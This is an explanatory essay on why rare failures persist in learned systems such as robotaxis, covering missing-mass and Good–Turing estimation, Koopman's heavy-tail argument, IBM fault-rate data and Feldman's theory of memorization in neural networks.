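# The long tail of real-world situations and why rare AI failures persist

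## Rare situations and how to count what has not been seen

The long tail of real-world situations consists of circumstances that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system meets in use. Software that learns from examples, such as a robotaxi's driving software, tends to handle these circumstances badly because it was trained on few or no examples of each. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As the crowd went home, at least two driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times.

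Most people will never have a firework go off under their car, but many have had some other strange experience on the road, and these experiences differ from person to person. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes two of his own. At naval air stations, he has seen stop signs that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. His other example was unusual only in how it combined ordinary things. He saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of it, which looked odd, so he slowed down. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he could not see, and if he had driven between the two, he would have dragged the dog down the road, and perhaps its owner too.

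The unit of counting here is the kind of situation, meaning a group of cases similar enough that learning to handle one helps with the others. Two road workers holding stop signs on different streets are cases of the same kind. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like them but is a different kind, because the car should respond differently. It should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and then go, whereas at the hand-held sign it should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

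Engineers call a situation an edge case when it is rare, or when a system's training data represent it poorly. A common situation can also be poorly represented. A federal regulator, in a July 2026 letter that Entrepreneur quotes, objected that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Koopman counts high-visibility vests, which are common, as an edge case for a car whose training data came from routes that avoided construction zones. An emergency scene can likewise be common in a city and still be an edge case for the car, which explains the car's failure but does not excuse it.

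### Long tails and heavy-tailed harm

The usual mathematical model of a long tail is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularized it through counts of words. Under this law, the i-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, so the second occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. If there are a million kinds, the most common one makes up about 7% of all cases and the top thousand together about 52%. The other 999,000 kinds make up the remaining 48%, although each accounts for less than one case in 14,000. An engineering team that has dealt with the thousand most common kinds has therefore dealt with roughly half of the cases that will occur.

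The idea that driving follows a curve like this is an assumption. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) put the heading "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" over his sketch of the real world. In a later essay he was only a little firmer, writing that edge cases "are expected to be" distributed that way.

Koopman uses "heavy tail" and "long tail" interchangeably to mean the large number of rare kinds of event. Heavy-tailed harm is a different concept, a distribution of damage in which a few extreme events account for much of the total. Koopman's lottery analogy illustrates it well, comparing a severe crash to winning Powerball in reverse. Someone who studied a million tickets would almost certainly never see the grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million, and would misjudge what tickets can pay. The lottery involves only one kind of event, buying a ticket, but the outcomes are wildly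 unequal. Conversely, thousands of rare kinds of event might each end in nothing worse than a stopped taxi. When harm is heavy-tailed, a fleet can cut its failure rate a great deal without reducing total harm much, if the failures that remain include the worst ones.

### The missing mass

After a system has met n cases, some kinds remain that it has never met. The missing mass, M, is the total probability that the next case belongs to one of them. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, writes its expected value as a sum over kinds. Assume that each case is an independent draw from the same distribution. A kind with probability p then stays absent from all n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and while absent it contributes p to the missing mass. Adding up over all kinds gives

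M = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

(Strictly, this is the average value of M; the actual value depends on which cases happened to turn up.)

When n = 1,000, a kind that makes up a tenth of all cases has almost certainly appeared, so it contributes almost nothing to M. A kind with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of still being absent, so it contributes about 0.00037. A kind with a probability of one in a million is almost certainly absent but contributes only about a millionth. A single kind adds most to M when its probability is close to 1/n, and much rarer kinds matter only if there are very many of them.

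The list of kinds in the sum can be infinite, and *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines the missing mass to allow for this. If the i-th kind on an infinite list has a probability proportional to 1/i², a steeper fall than Zipf's, then after 1,000 cases infinitely many kinds are still unseen, with a total probability of about 2.2%. After a million cases there are still infinitely many, but their total probability is about 0.07%. The Zipf list has only a million kinds, yet after a million cases about 15% of the probability still lies in kinds that have not appeared. (A pure Zipf list must be finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.) The number of unseen kinds is therefore a poor guide to how often one will turn up, and how fast M falls depends on the shape of the tail.

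Unseen kinds of situations will always remain, but that does not mean they will always be likely. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, the Bosch researchers Gansch and Adee (2023) use the term ontological uncertainty for complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the world being modeled. Their example is a model of two planets that fails because it leaves out a third. They write that this uncertainty "can never be completely disregarded" for autonomous systems in an open environment. This implies that M is above zero, but not how large it is. Gansch and Adee also expect developers to justify a product's release partly by arguing that its ontological uncertainty is low enough.

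### Turing's estimate

M can be estimated even though it concerns what has not appeared. The standard estimate came out of wartime codebreaking, as Zabell (2023) recounts in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*. To send a message on the German Navy's Enigma machine, an operator picked a three-letter group, or trigram, from a book and enciphered it with one of nine tables. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the centre of British signals intelligence, needed to know which table was in use that day. They ran each table backwards to get a candidate trigram and scored the candidates by popularity, because the operators did not choose at random (they favoured trigrams at the top of a block, particularly on the book's central pages). But there were 26³ = 17,576 possible trigrams, and the codebreakers had so little data that many had never turned up. The obvious estimate, the count divided by the total,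 gives each of those a probability of zero.

Alan Turing, who headed the section, saw that the "frequencies of the frequencies" held useful information: how many trigrams had appeared once, how many twice, and so on. Write n₁ for the number that appeared once, n₂ for the number that appeared twice, and in general nᵣ for the number that appeared r times, in a sample of N. Turing's estimate for the probability of any one trigram that had appeared r times was

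(r + 1)nᵣ₊₁ / (N nᵣ)

For a trigram that had never appeared, r is 0 and the estimate is n₁/(N n₀). There are n₀ such trigrams, so their combined estimated probability is n₀ × n₁/(N n₀) = n₁/N, which can be calculated without knowing how many unseen kinds there are.

Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, dates the work to 1940 or 1941 in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979). He published the method in 1953, with Turing's permission, in a paper on sampling species. He gave Turing "a very large part of the credit" but, as Zabell notes, did not mention the codebreaking or his own affiliation with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

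A kind that appears exactly once in the data is a singleton, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the number of observations, n. Hsu points to an interpretation that explains why singletons are counted. Each observation is set aside in turn and checked against the rest. If its kind doesn't appear among them, it would have been new to anyone who had seen only those other observations. This happens exactly when the observation is a singleton, so the share that would have been new is the number of singletons over n.

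Suppose a driverless fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, its engineers have sorted them into kinds, and 120 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next logged event is of a new kind is then about 120/1,000, or 12%. If the fleet logs one unusual event every 10,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about every 83,000 miles. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at 0.6179/n, where n is the number of events. For 1,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 12% but not for one of 0.01%.

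The estimate depends heavily on how finely the engineers sort the log. It is zero if they file everything under "something in the road", because there are no singletons, and 100% if they record the weather, the hour and the colour of every object, because each event becomes a singleton. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a similar effect in motion data from wearable sensors. They split 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity until they had 78 states, and the share of the probability in thinly covered states rose with each split.

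Their headline figure, that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five observations, deserves some caution for the same reason. They report it for both wearables and hospital records, but the hospital data are only 275 admissions, sorted by the first four digits of a diagnosis code. Sorting so few cases so finely will leave most categories nearly empty in almost any hospital. The figure also doesn't estimate the missing mass, because it includes states that were observed up to four times.

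This is why the definition of a kind has to refer to learning. Two events are of the same kind if practice on one helps with the other, regardless of how they are labeled in a log. This makes the count meaningful, but the right sorting then depends on the system, and a log does not include it.

### From unseen kinds to failures

Meeting a new kind is not the same as failing. Residual error is the rate of failure that remains after training, testing and repair, and since the next case must belong either to a new kind or to a familiar one, it splits into two parts:

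residual error = M × (failure rate on new kinds) + (1 − M) × (failure rate on familiar kinds)

Pal and colleagues prove a version of this for accuracy, using a minimum number of observations in place of "familiar" in the formula above. The proof takes a couple of lines and assumes nothing about how the system works, so the only dispute is about which numbers to put into the formula.

If M is 12%, as in the log, and the system fails on 30% of events of a new kind and 1% of familiar ones (both failure rates are invented), the residual error is 3.6% plus 0.9%, or about 4.5%. About four in five failures then involve a new kind of event. Lowering the failure rate on new kinds to 5% would cut the residual error to about 1.5% without changing M. Lowering M to zero instead would leave an error of 1%, because the system also fails on familiar events.

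The identity counts all failures equally, so a stalled taxi counts as much as a fatal crash. To measure harm, we have to weight each kind of failure by its consequences, as Pal and colleagues do in a risk-weighted version of their measure. If harm is heavy-tailed, a few of those weights dominate the result.

The formula for M also assumed that every case comes from the same distribution. That assumption fails under drift, which is any change in the world, or in where a system is used, that brings in new kinds of situation. In Phoenix, a Waymo car drove down a light-rail track and its passenger jumped out. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* cites Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, who noted that there was construction in the area and that the light rail there was less than a year old. Outdated maps are a plausible guess at the cause,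 but Waymo had not explained the incident. The example still shows how a street that a car has driven many times can become a new kind of situation.

Drift raises M again. Suppose experience has brought M down to 1%, and then the world changes so that 5% of cases are of new kinds. M jumps to about 6%, but the Good–Turing estimate from the old log stays at 1% because the log contains only cases from before the change. If such changes continue, M levels off where learning lowers it as fast as drift raises it.

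Expansion into new cities has the same effect. Koopman lists local customs that a car would have to learn, such as parking chairs, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and the "Pittsburgh Left". The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the service, already in 15 US cities, continues to spread. Waymo's fleet has also grown fivefold, which must account for some of this, since five times as many cars on the same streets would meet about five times as many surprises a week with no change in M. Only the new streets raise M, and a count of incidents in the news cannot separate their effect from that of the larger fleet.

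M can also be large without drift. Pal and colleagues point out that a test for changes in the data can correctly find none while rare kinds of situations that were always present still cause most of the trouble.

Most of the argument over whether rare failures can be eliminated is about one term or another of the identity. Some people think new kinds of situations will never run out and M will stay large enough to matter. Others expect M, and the error with it, to keep falling as experience accumulates. Still others accept that M may stay high but expect a low failure rate on new kinds, because they think a capable enough system can handle most of what it has never encountered. Some engineers reply that a car that detects an unfamiliar scene can stop or ask a person for help, so a failure to cope does not have to hurt anyone.

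## The view that new kinds of failure never run out

Since 2018 Koopman has argued that a robotaxi company cannot make its cars safe by find-and-fix alone, which means waiting for failures, diagnosing them and repairing them one kind at a time. He called the obstacle the "heavy tail ceiling". In a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety this way. He bases the argument on a short calculation.

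### Two ways to spend a billion miles

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, starts from a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Testers would have to drive three to ten times that distance to show that a car meets the target, so he allows a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then works out two examples of where a company would stand after driving that far. In both, the car starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles.

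In the first example there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind occurs about ten times during the test, so the engineers have several chances to notice it, and "with luck, all bugs are fixed". If surprises occur at random, the chance that a given kind never occurs during the test is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will probably see all 100.

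The second example has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The overall rate is the same, one surprise per million miles, so the car meets about 1,000 in a billion miles. But nearly every one is of a different kind, so the engineers have seen only about 1% of the kinds. If they fix all of those perfectly, the other 99,000 kinds still produce one surprise every 1.01 million miles. The thousand repairs have added only about 10,000 miles to the average distance between surprises.

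A company could tell from its own log which example it resembled, provided its engineers logged every surprise before repairing anything. In the first example, almost no kind of surprise appears only once in the log, so the Good–Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that will be of a new kind is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%.

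Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because even a billion simulated miles include only the objects and events that somebody thought to add. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman describes a test car that misjudged its distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. No amount of simulated driving would have exposed this mistake unless the simulator included kangaroos.

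In the second example, Koopman assumes that there are very many equally rare kinds of failure and that each repair fixes only one kind. He had not measured any of this, so the example shows only what would happen if these assumptions were true.

### Ordinary things in new combinations

The main reason to expect very many kinds of failure is that ordinary things can combine in very many ways. A decent set of training data would include everything in Koopman's two examples, a stop sign on a fixed pole and one in a road worker's hand. But the right action for the car depends on how the person, the pole and the sign are related. Koopman's clues include whether the person is wearing high-visibility clothing, whether a construction zone is in view (it might be around a corner), whether the pole touches the road surface, and whether the sign is where a permanent sign would be. If each of these four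 clues can be present or absent, the scene has 2⁴ = 16 versions. Twenty such clues give about a million versions, and forty give about a trillion. Stop signs also appear in other scenes, such as on a folded arm on the side of a school bus or on a student's T-shirt.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about the car's own software. If there are 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause trouble, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sources of problems. (This counts the same six subsystems in every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion different sets of six, still far too many to patch one by one.) If 30% of a car's problems come from such interactions, engineers could spend millions of hours on them and make little progress. The essay concludes that iterative improvement "won't ever push the rate of failures close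 to zero".

One reader replied that having many possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". This is correct, because counting the possible combinations doesn't show how likely it is that one of them will occur, or that the car will mishandle it. For example, a car that has learned to wait for a worker to flip a hand-held sign will usually wait regardless of the color of the worker's trousers.

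Koopman has drawn a similar distinction in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). The paper calls a combination of normal operating conditions a corner case, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It defines an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention", so a corner case is an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination creates a new difficulty. Many of the trillion combinations would not be edge cases, because the car would handle them without special work.

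His broader 2026 definition also includes common situations, and he adds that unless the equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case". This is a sensible rule for safety engineers, but it makes it hard to test the claim that edge cases never run out. If every mistake is an edge case, the claim means that cars will keep making mistakes, and that would need separate evidence.

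### Fault rates in IBM's software

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM products is the classic record of how often individual faults in ordinary software cause trouble. It used design errors that customers reported from 1975 through 1980. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that it is one of the few studies with usage data, which IBM had because it charged customers by machine use.

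Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce Adams's figures for nine major products. The products have very similar distributions, so the averages represent them well:

| Average time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
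| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The most common of these faults cause failures about 3,000 times as often as the rarest. The bottom two rows contain 1.4% of the faults but account for 53.7% of the failures, while the top two rows contain 61.6% of the faults but account for only 2.9% of the failures.

Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults they had not yet run into. Installing a fix took effort, and the fix could introduce a new fault. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which turned up early. For most faults found after a program had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to install a fix only after the fault caused a problem.

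That advice makes sense for a mainframe customer, who will almost certainly never see a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years, but it makes less sense for a robotaxi fleet, where such a fault might kill someone. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's, a fault that each car has once in 5,000 years occurs about every 15 months.

The rarest third of the faults in Adams's table causes less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, confuses the share of faults with the share of failures. He says that the best statistical testing can find only faults that cause a failure at least once per 100,000 hours or so. Since a third of Adams's faults are much rarer than that, he concludes that testing will find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. His conclusion still holds, because 100,000 hours is only about 11 years, and faults with longer intervals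 than that cause about 46% of the failures in the table.

In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) give another reason not to judge a system by the number of faults its engineers have found. In two releases of a major commercial system, testers found almost all the pre-release faults in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that these modules may have been better tested, but they had no data on testing effort to check this.

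Koopman's rule of thumb is close to Adams's figures. In 2020 Koopman wrote that the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems, and in Adams's IBM data the most common 9% of faults cause 85% of the failures. But in Koopman's example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, 10% of the kinds cause 10% of the surprises. This example fits a mature system better, because once engineers have fixed the common faults, the rest are all rare and further repairs help much less than the early ones did.

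### How fast find-and-fix works

Suppose that a kind of failure occurs λ times per mile on average, and that engineers fix it perfectly the first time they see it. The probability that it hasn't occurred after t miles is e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. If λ is large, the engineers have almost certainly fixed it already. If λ is very small, it rarely causes trouble. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. If there are N kinds in total, the expected failure rate after t miles is therefore at most

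N/(et)

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound for software in 1996 in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. It holds no matter how failure rates vary between faults.

In Koopman's second example, each of the 100,000 kinds has a λ of one per 100 billion miles. After 100 billion miles, the failure rate is one surprise per 2.7 million miles, the highest the bound permits for any set of 100,000 kinds at that mileage. But the rate keeps falling, and after a trillion miles there is only about one surprise per 22 billion miles.

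Nobody will test-drive a car for a trillion miles. Even halving the original rate would take 69 billion miles, which by Koopman's measure is about 1,700 round trips on every road in the world. His premises therefore imply very slow progress at any mileage a company could afford, but not a fixed minimum failure rate. Koopman made a similar point in 2020, when he wrote that finding enough edge cases "might take too long".

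Even if the list of kinds of failure is infinite, the kinds must get rarer along it, so with enough driving the total rate of those still unseen becomes as small as you like.

Most large systems improve faster at first than Koopman's second example, because some of their faults are much more common than others. Brady, Anderson and Ball show in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that, under fairly general assumptions, the failure rate of a large program falls as k/t, where t is the amount of testing and k is a constant. Testers therefore have to double the total amount of testing to double the time between failures. They add that a program meant to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

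Adding up λe^(−λt) over the rows of Adams's table gives the failure rate that would remain under perfect find-and-fix. The rate would fall by 62% after ten years of combined use by all customers, by 88% after 100 years, and by about 98% after 1,000 years. The later figures are probably too optimistic, because the table leaves out faults so rare that no customer reported them. Each tenfold increase in use removes a worthwhile share of the remaining failures, much more than the 1% removed after a billion miles in Koopman's second example.

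These calculations assume that the system is used in the same way throughout. Testing removes only the faults that the tests trigger, and Brady and colleagues observe that when a debugging team hands its "tested" program to another tester, important bugs often turn up quite quickly. Moving a robotaxi to a new city can similarly expose faults that its earlier driving did not trigger.

### What could create a floor

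The failure rate could stop falling if repairs created new faults as fast as they removed old ones. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures in his study to earlier attempts to fix something else, but Brady and colleagues cite him for a model in which each repair removes 0.85 of a fault on average. These claims are hard to reconcile unless faults introduced by repairs cause failures unusually often. Cobb and Mills had some reason to emphasize the dangers of debugging, because they were promoting a method of writing software that avoids it. If the figure of 0.85 is right, bad repairs slow the decline in the failure rate but don't stop it.

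Drift can also keep the failure rate from falling to zero, because it keeps raising the missing mass, the probability of meeting a situation not seen before. Cobb and Mills reject the idea that software failures are unavoidable, citing an IBM typewriter whose software had gone more than six years, with millions of users, without a reported failure. But the typewriter's keys stayed the same, so its record doesn't show that failures would stop in a changing setting, such as a city that builds new light-rail lines.

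In his July 2026 essay, Koopman calls edge cases a problem "that is never going away", partly because there are "for practical purposes, an infinite number" of them. He also says that the world is always changing, and that retraining a car on an edge case might not fix it. As an example of retraining that didn't work, he cites a Wired report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects, though he says this is speculative, that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from the sensor data to the driving. If such a system learns a bad behavior, it can be hard to work out what training data would change it.

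He expects training data made by generative AI to help, but probably not enough, and he doubts that anyone will solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, he thinks robotaxis will need remote staff to help them with strange situations. He is less definite about safety. He says the question was always whether companies could catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they could catch every one. He answers "Perhaps", but warns that this is "easily a decade away" if it can be done at all.

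In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that big technology companies have got there by fixing bugs as they came up. The essay's author answered that if even one in a hundred of those bugs had killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business years ago. Fixing bugs as they come up can work for cars too, but the threshold is much lower and takes much longer to reach.

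Waiting for failures before fixing them is also unsafe, however quickly engineers work. Each kind of surprise has to cause at least one failure before they can fix it, so dealing with 100,000 kinds means at least 100,000 unsafe surprises. Koopman points out that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for planes to crash. The number of failures could be higher still, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and many can meet the same surprise at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give blizzards, Halloween costumes and clock changes as examples. By the time engineers have diagnosed the first failure, dozens of other cars may have had it too.

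### How far one repair reaches

The remaining assumption in Koopman's second example is that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that his 100,000 kinds fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and that fixing any one member of a group fixes the other 999. Each group then behaves like a single kind that occurs once per 100 million miles, as in his first example, where a billion miles was plenty. With groups of 100, the same billion miles would reduce the rate to one surprise per 2.7 million miles, and with groups of ten, to only one per 1.1 million.

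Strictly speaking, each of these groups is then a single kind, so the number of kinds depends on how broadly the system generalizes. Koopman accepted in 2018 that it would help to generalize from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. But he thinks that machine learning has "no common sense", whereas people usually muddle through. For example, he slowed down for a dog on its hind legs without having practiced for that situation.

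Adams's data can't show how widely a lesson generalizes in a system that learns from examples. A programmer who corrects a line of code in a mainframe program has usually fixed one fault, and would not expect the program to improve at anything else.

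## The theorem that rare examples must be memorized

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a precise model of what a system gains from an example that is the only one of its kind. Feldman built the model to explain why neural networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. To do this, a network has to fit mislabeled pictures and oddities that resemble nothing else in the data. Classical learning theory treats that as overfitting, which should make the network worse. The same training methods can even fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when the labels are assigned at random.

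Feldman attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to a shortage of examples of rare kinds. In data with a long tail, a network that did not memorize unusual examples would also lose its only example of many kinds that will appear again.

### Memorization as a difference of two probabilities

Feldman calls a label memorized if the network gets it right only because that example was in the training data. To measure this, imagine training the network many times on the whole dataset, then many times on the dataset without example i. The memorization score is

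mem(i) = Pr[right on i, trained with i] − Pr[right on i, trained without i]

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Suppose networks trained with a photo of a kiwi always label it "bird", while networks trained on the same data without it do so 10% of the time. The photo then has a score of 0.9. A photo of a sparrow would score close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other sparrows in the data.

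The average score over a whole dataset is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. If a network gets all its training examples right and 70% of new ones, its average score is about 0.3, so it must be memorizing many labels.

### What it costs to ignore a singleton

Feldman's basic model has N kinds, and all members of a kind have the same label. Each kind gets its frequency at random from a list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A learner (any method that turns examples into predictions) may be given the list, but not which kind has which frequency. The labels are independent of the frequencies.

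The learner sees n examples. Feldman proves that, whatever method it uses,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same amount of data, and it is usually well above zero. If α is the frequency of a kind picked at random, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once in n examples. A kind with frequency α turns up exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and the formula averages α weighted by those probabilities (the n cancels).

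The proof starts from the fact that, once the learner has seen the data, the expected frequency of any singleton's kind is τ₁, whatever its label. A learner that gets the singleton wrong will also get future cases of that kind wrong, which adds τ₁ to its expected error. Summing over the singletons it gets wrong gives the bound. The full theorem does the same for kinds seen twice, three times and so on. The best learner gives each kind it has seen the label it saw, and each unseen kind the most likely label.

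For a kind seen once, Turing's wartime formula estimates τ₁ as 2n₂/(n × n₁), where n₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n₂ is the number seen twice. An engineer could therefore estimate τ₁ from a log without knowing the list of frequencies.

Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. On average, about 37,000 of the kinds never appear, 8,500 appear once and 2,000 appear twice. Turing's formula then gives a τ₁ of about 0.47/n, which matches Feldman's figure, so a kind that appeared once in these 50,000 examples will appear about 0.47 times, on average, in the next 50,000.

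The singletons are about 17% of the training data, and their kinds will make up about 8% of future cases (0.47 × 17%). If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on these kinds is wrong nine times in ten, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a new example belongs to a kind absent from the training data is the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, here about 17%. Guesses about unseen kinds are wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error of about 15%. Ignoring the training examples that are the only one of their kind raises the error to about 22%.

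### Why the learner can't keep only the useful ones

0.47/n is an average over kinds with very different frequencies. The rarest kind in the Zipf example has a frequency of only about 0.09/n, so memorizing an example of it is worth about a fifth of that average.

In a second example of Feldman's, half of the probability belongs to n/2 "atypical" kinds with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half to n²/2 "outlier" kinds with a frequency of 1/n² each. A sample of n = 50,000 contains about 9,200 atypical kinds that appear exactly once and about 25,000 outliers. Those 9,200 kinds make up about 18% of future cases, while the sampled outlier kinds together make up about one case in 100,000, so the learner could forget all the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy.

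But the learner has 34,200 examples that each appeared once, and the data doesn't show which group each example came from. Unless the learner knows the true frequencies, it has to memorize all of them to benefit from the 27% that matter.

This also explains why the usual theoretical guarantees lead to the wrong choice here. A guarantee that holds for every possible set of frequencies must cover the case in which all the singletons are outliers. Someone who used such a guarantee to decide how much a network should memorize would have it memorize no singletons.

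Similar reasoning applies to mislabeled examples. If a photo with the wrong label belongs to a common kind, the other photos reveal the mistake, and memorizing the label can reduce accuracy. If the photo is a singleton, its label may be the best evidence available. Feldman shows that the learner should then fit the label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Failing to fit it raises the expected error by τ₁ times the difference between that label's probability and the probability of the next most likely label.

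In Feldman's basic model, memorizing an outlier does no damage elsewhere. Repairing ordinary software is different, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

The size of the loss depends on how many kinds have frequencies near 1/n. If every kind is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the singletons causes almost no loss, however many there are. This is true of Koopman's example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, because after about 1,000 surprises, each kind's share of future surprises is only 0.01/n.

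In the basic model, each kind is a single point that can recur exactly, but real photographs almost never do. Feldman therefore adds an assumption he calls coupling, which is that the learner's answer on one member of a kind tends to match its answers on the others. The weaker the coupling, the smaller the loss from ignoring a singleton. He shows that coupling holds for nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, if the kinds are far enough apart. It also holds for some linear classifiers, and he thinks it likely holds for neural networks.

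### Experiments on three sets of images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Measuring memorization directly would have meant leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks for each of the two smaller datasets and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training data. They then estimated each example's memorization score as the difference in accuracy on that example between the networks trained with it and those trained without it.

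The same networks also give an estimate of influence, which is how much training on a particular image improves accuracy on a particular test image.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples had scores above 0.25. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the digits vary less and each has thousands of examples. As the theory predicts, the high-scoring images were a mix of unusual but correctly labeled pictures, ambiguous pictures and mislabeled ones.

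When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorized 32% of ImageNet's training examples, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing a random 32% lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The memorized examples therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average examples did, but this comparison alone would be fairly weak support for the theory.

Matched pairs of training and test images provide better evidence. The theory implies that some memorized training images should each greatly improve accuracy on a few test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

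| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most about 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 matched test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. On the other 9,112 test images, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

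Most of these examples helped with only one or two test images in 10,000, which suggests that repairing one rare failure fixes few others. The search for pairs would have missed an example that helped a little with hundreds of test images, but removing many such examples would have lowered accuracy across the whole test set, and accuracy didn't fall that way. The networks date from 2020 and learned each dataset from scratch, so a system with much broader training might learn more from each example.

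Pairs with an influence above 40 points are less interesting, because the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos, which is an accident of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs show different scenes that look very similar.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, which failed. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. The earlier layers had learned to represent the odd images as similar to other members of their class, so most of the memorization was in those layers.

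Some earlier evidence went against the theory. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found ways to make networks worse at fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of their restricted networks still fit the real training labels almost perfectly, but had test accuracy of at most 78%. Such a large gap between training and test accuracy means the networks were still memorizing many real labels.

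### Storing the whole example

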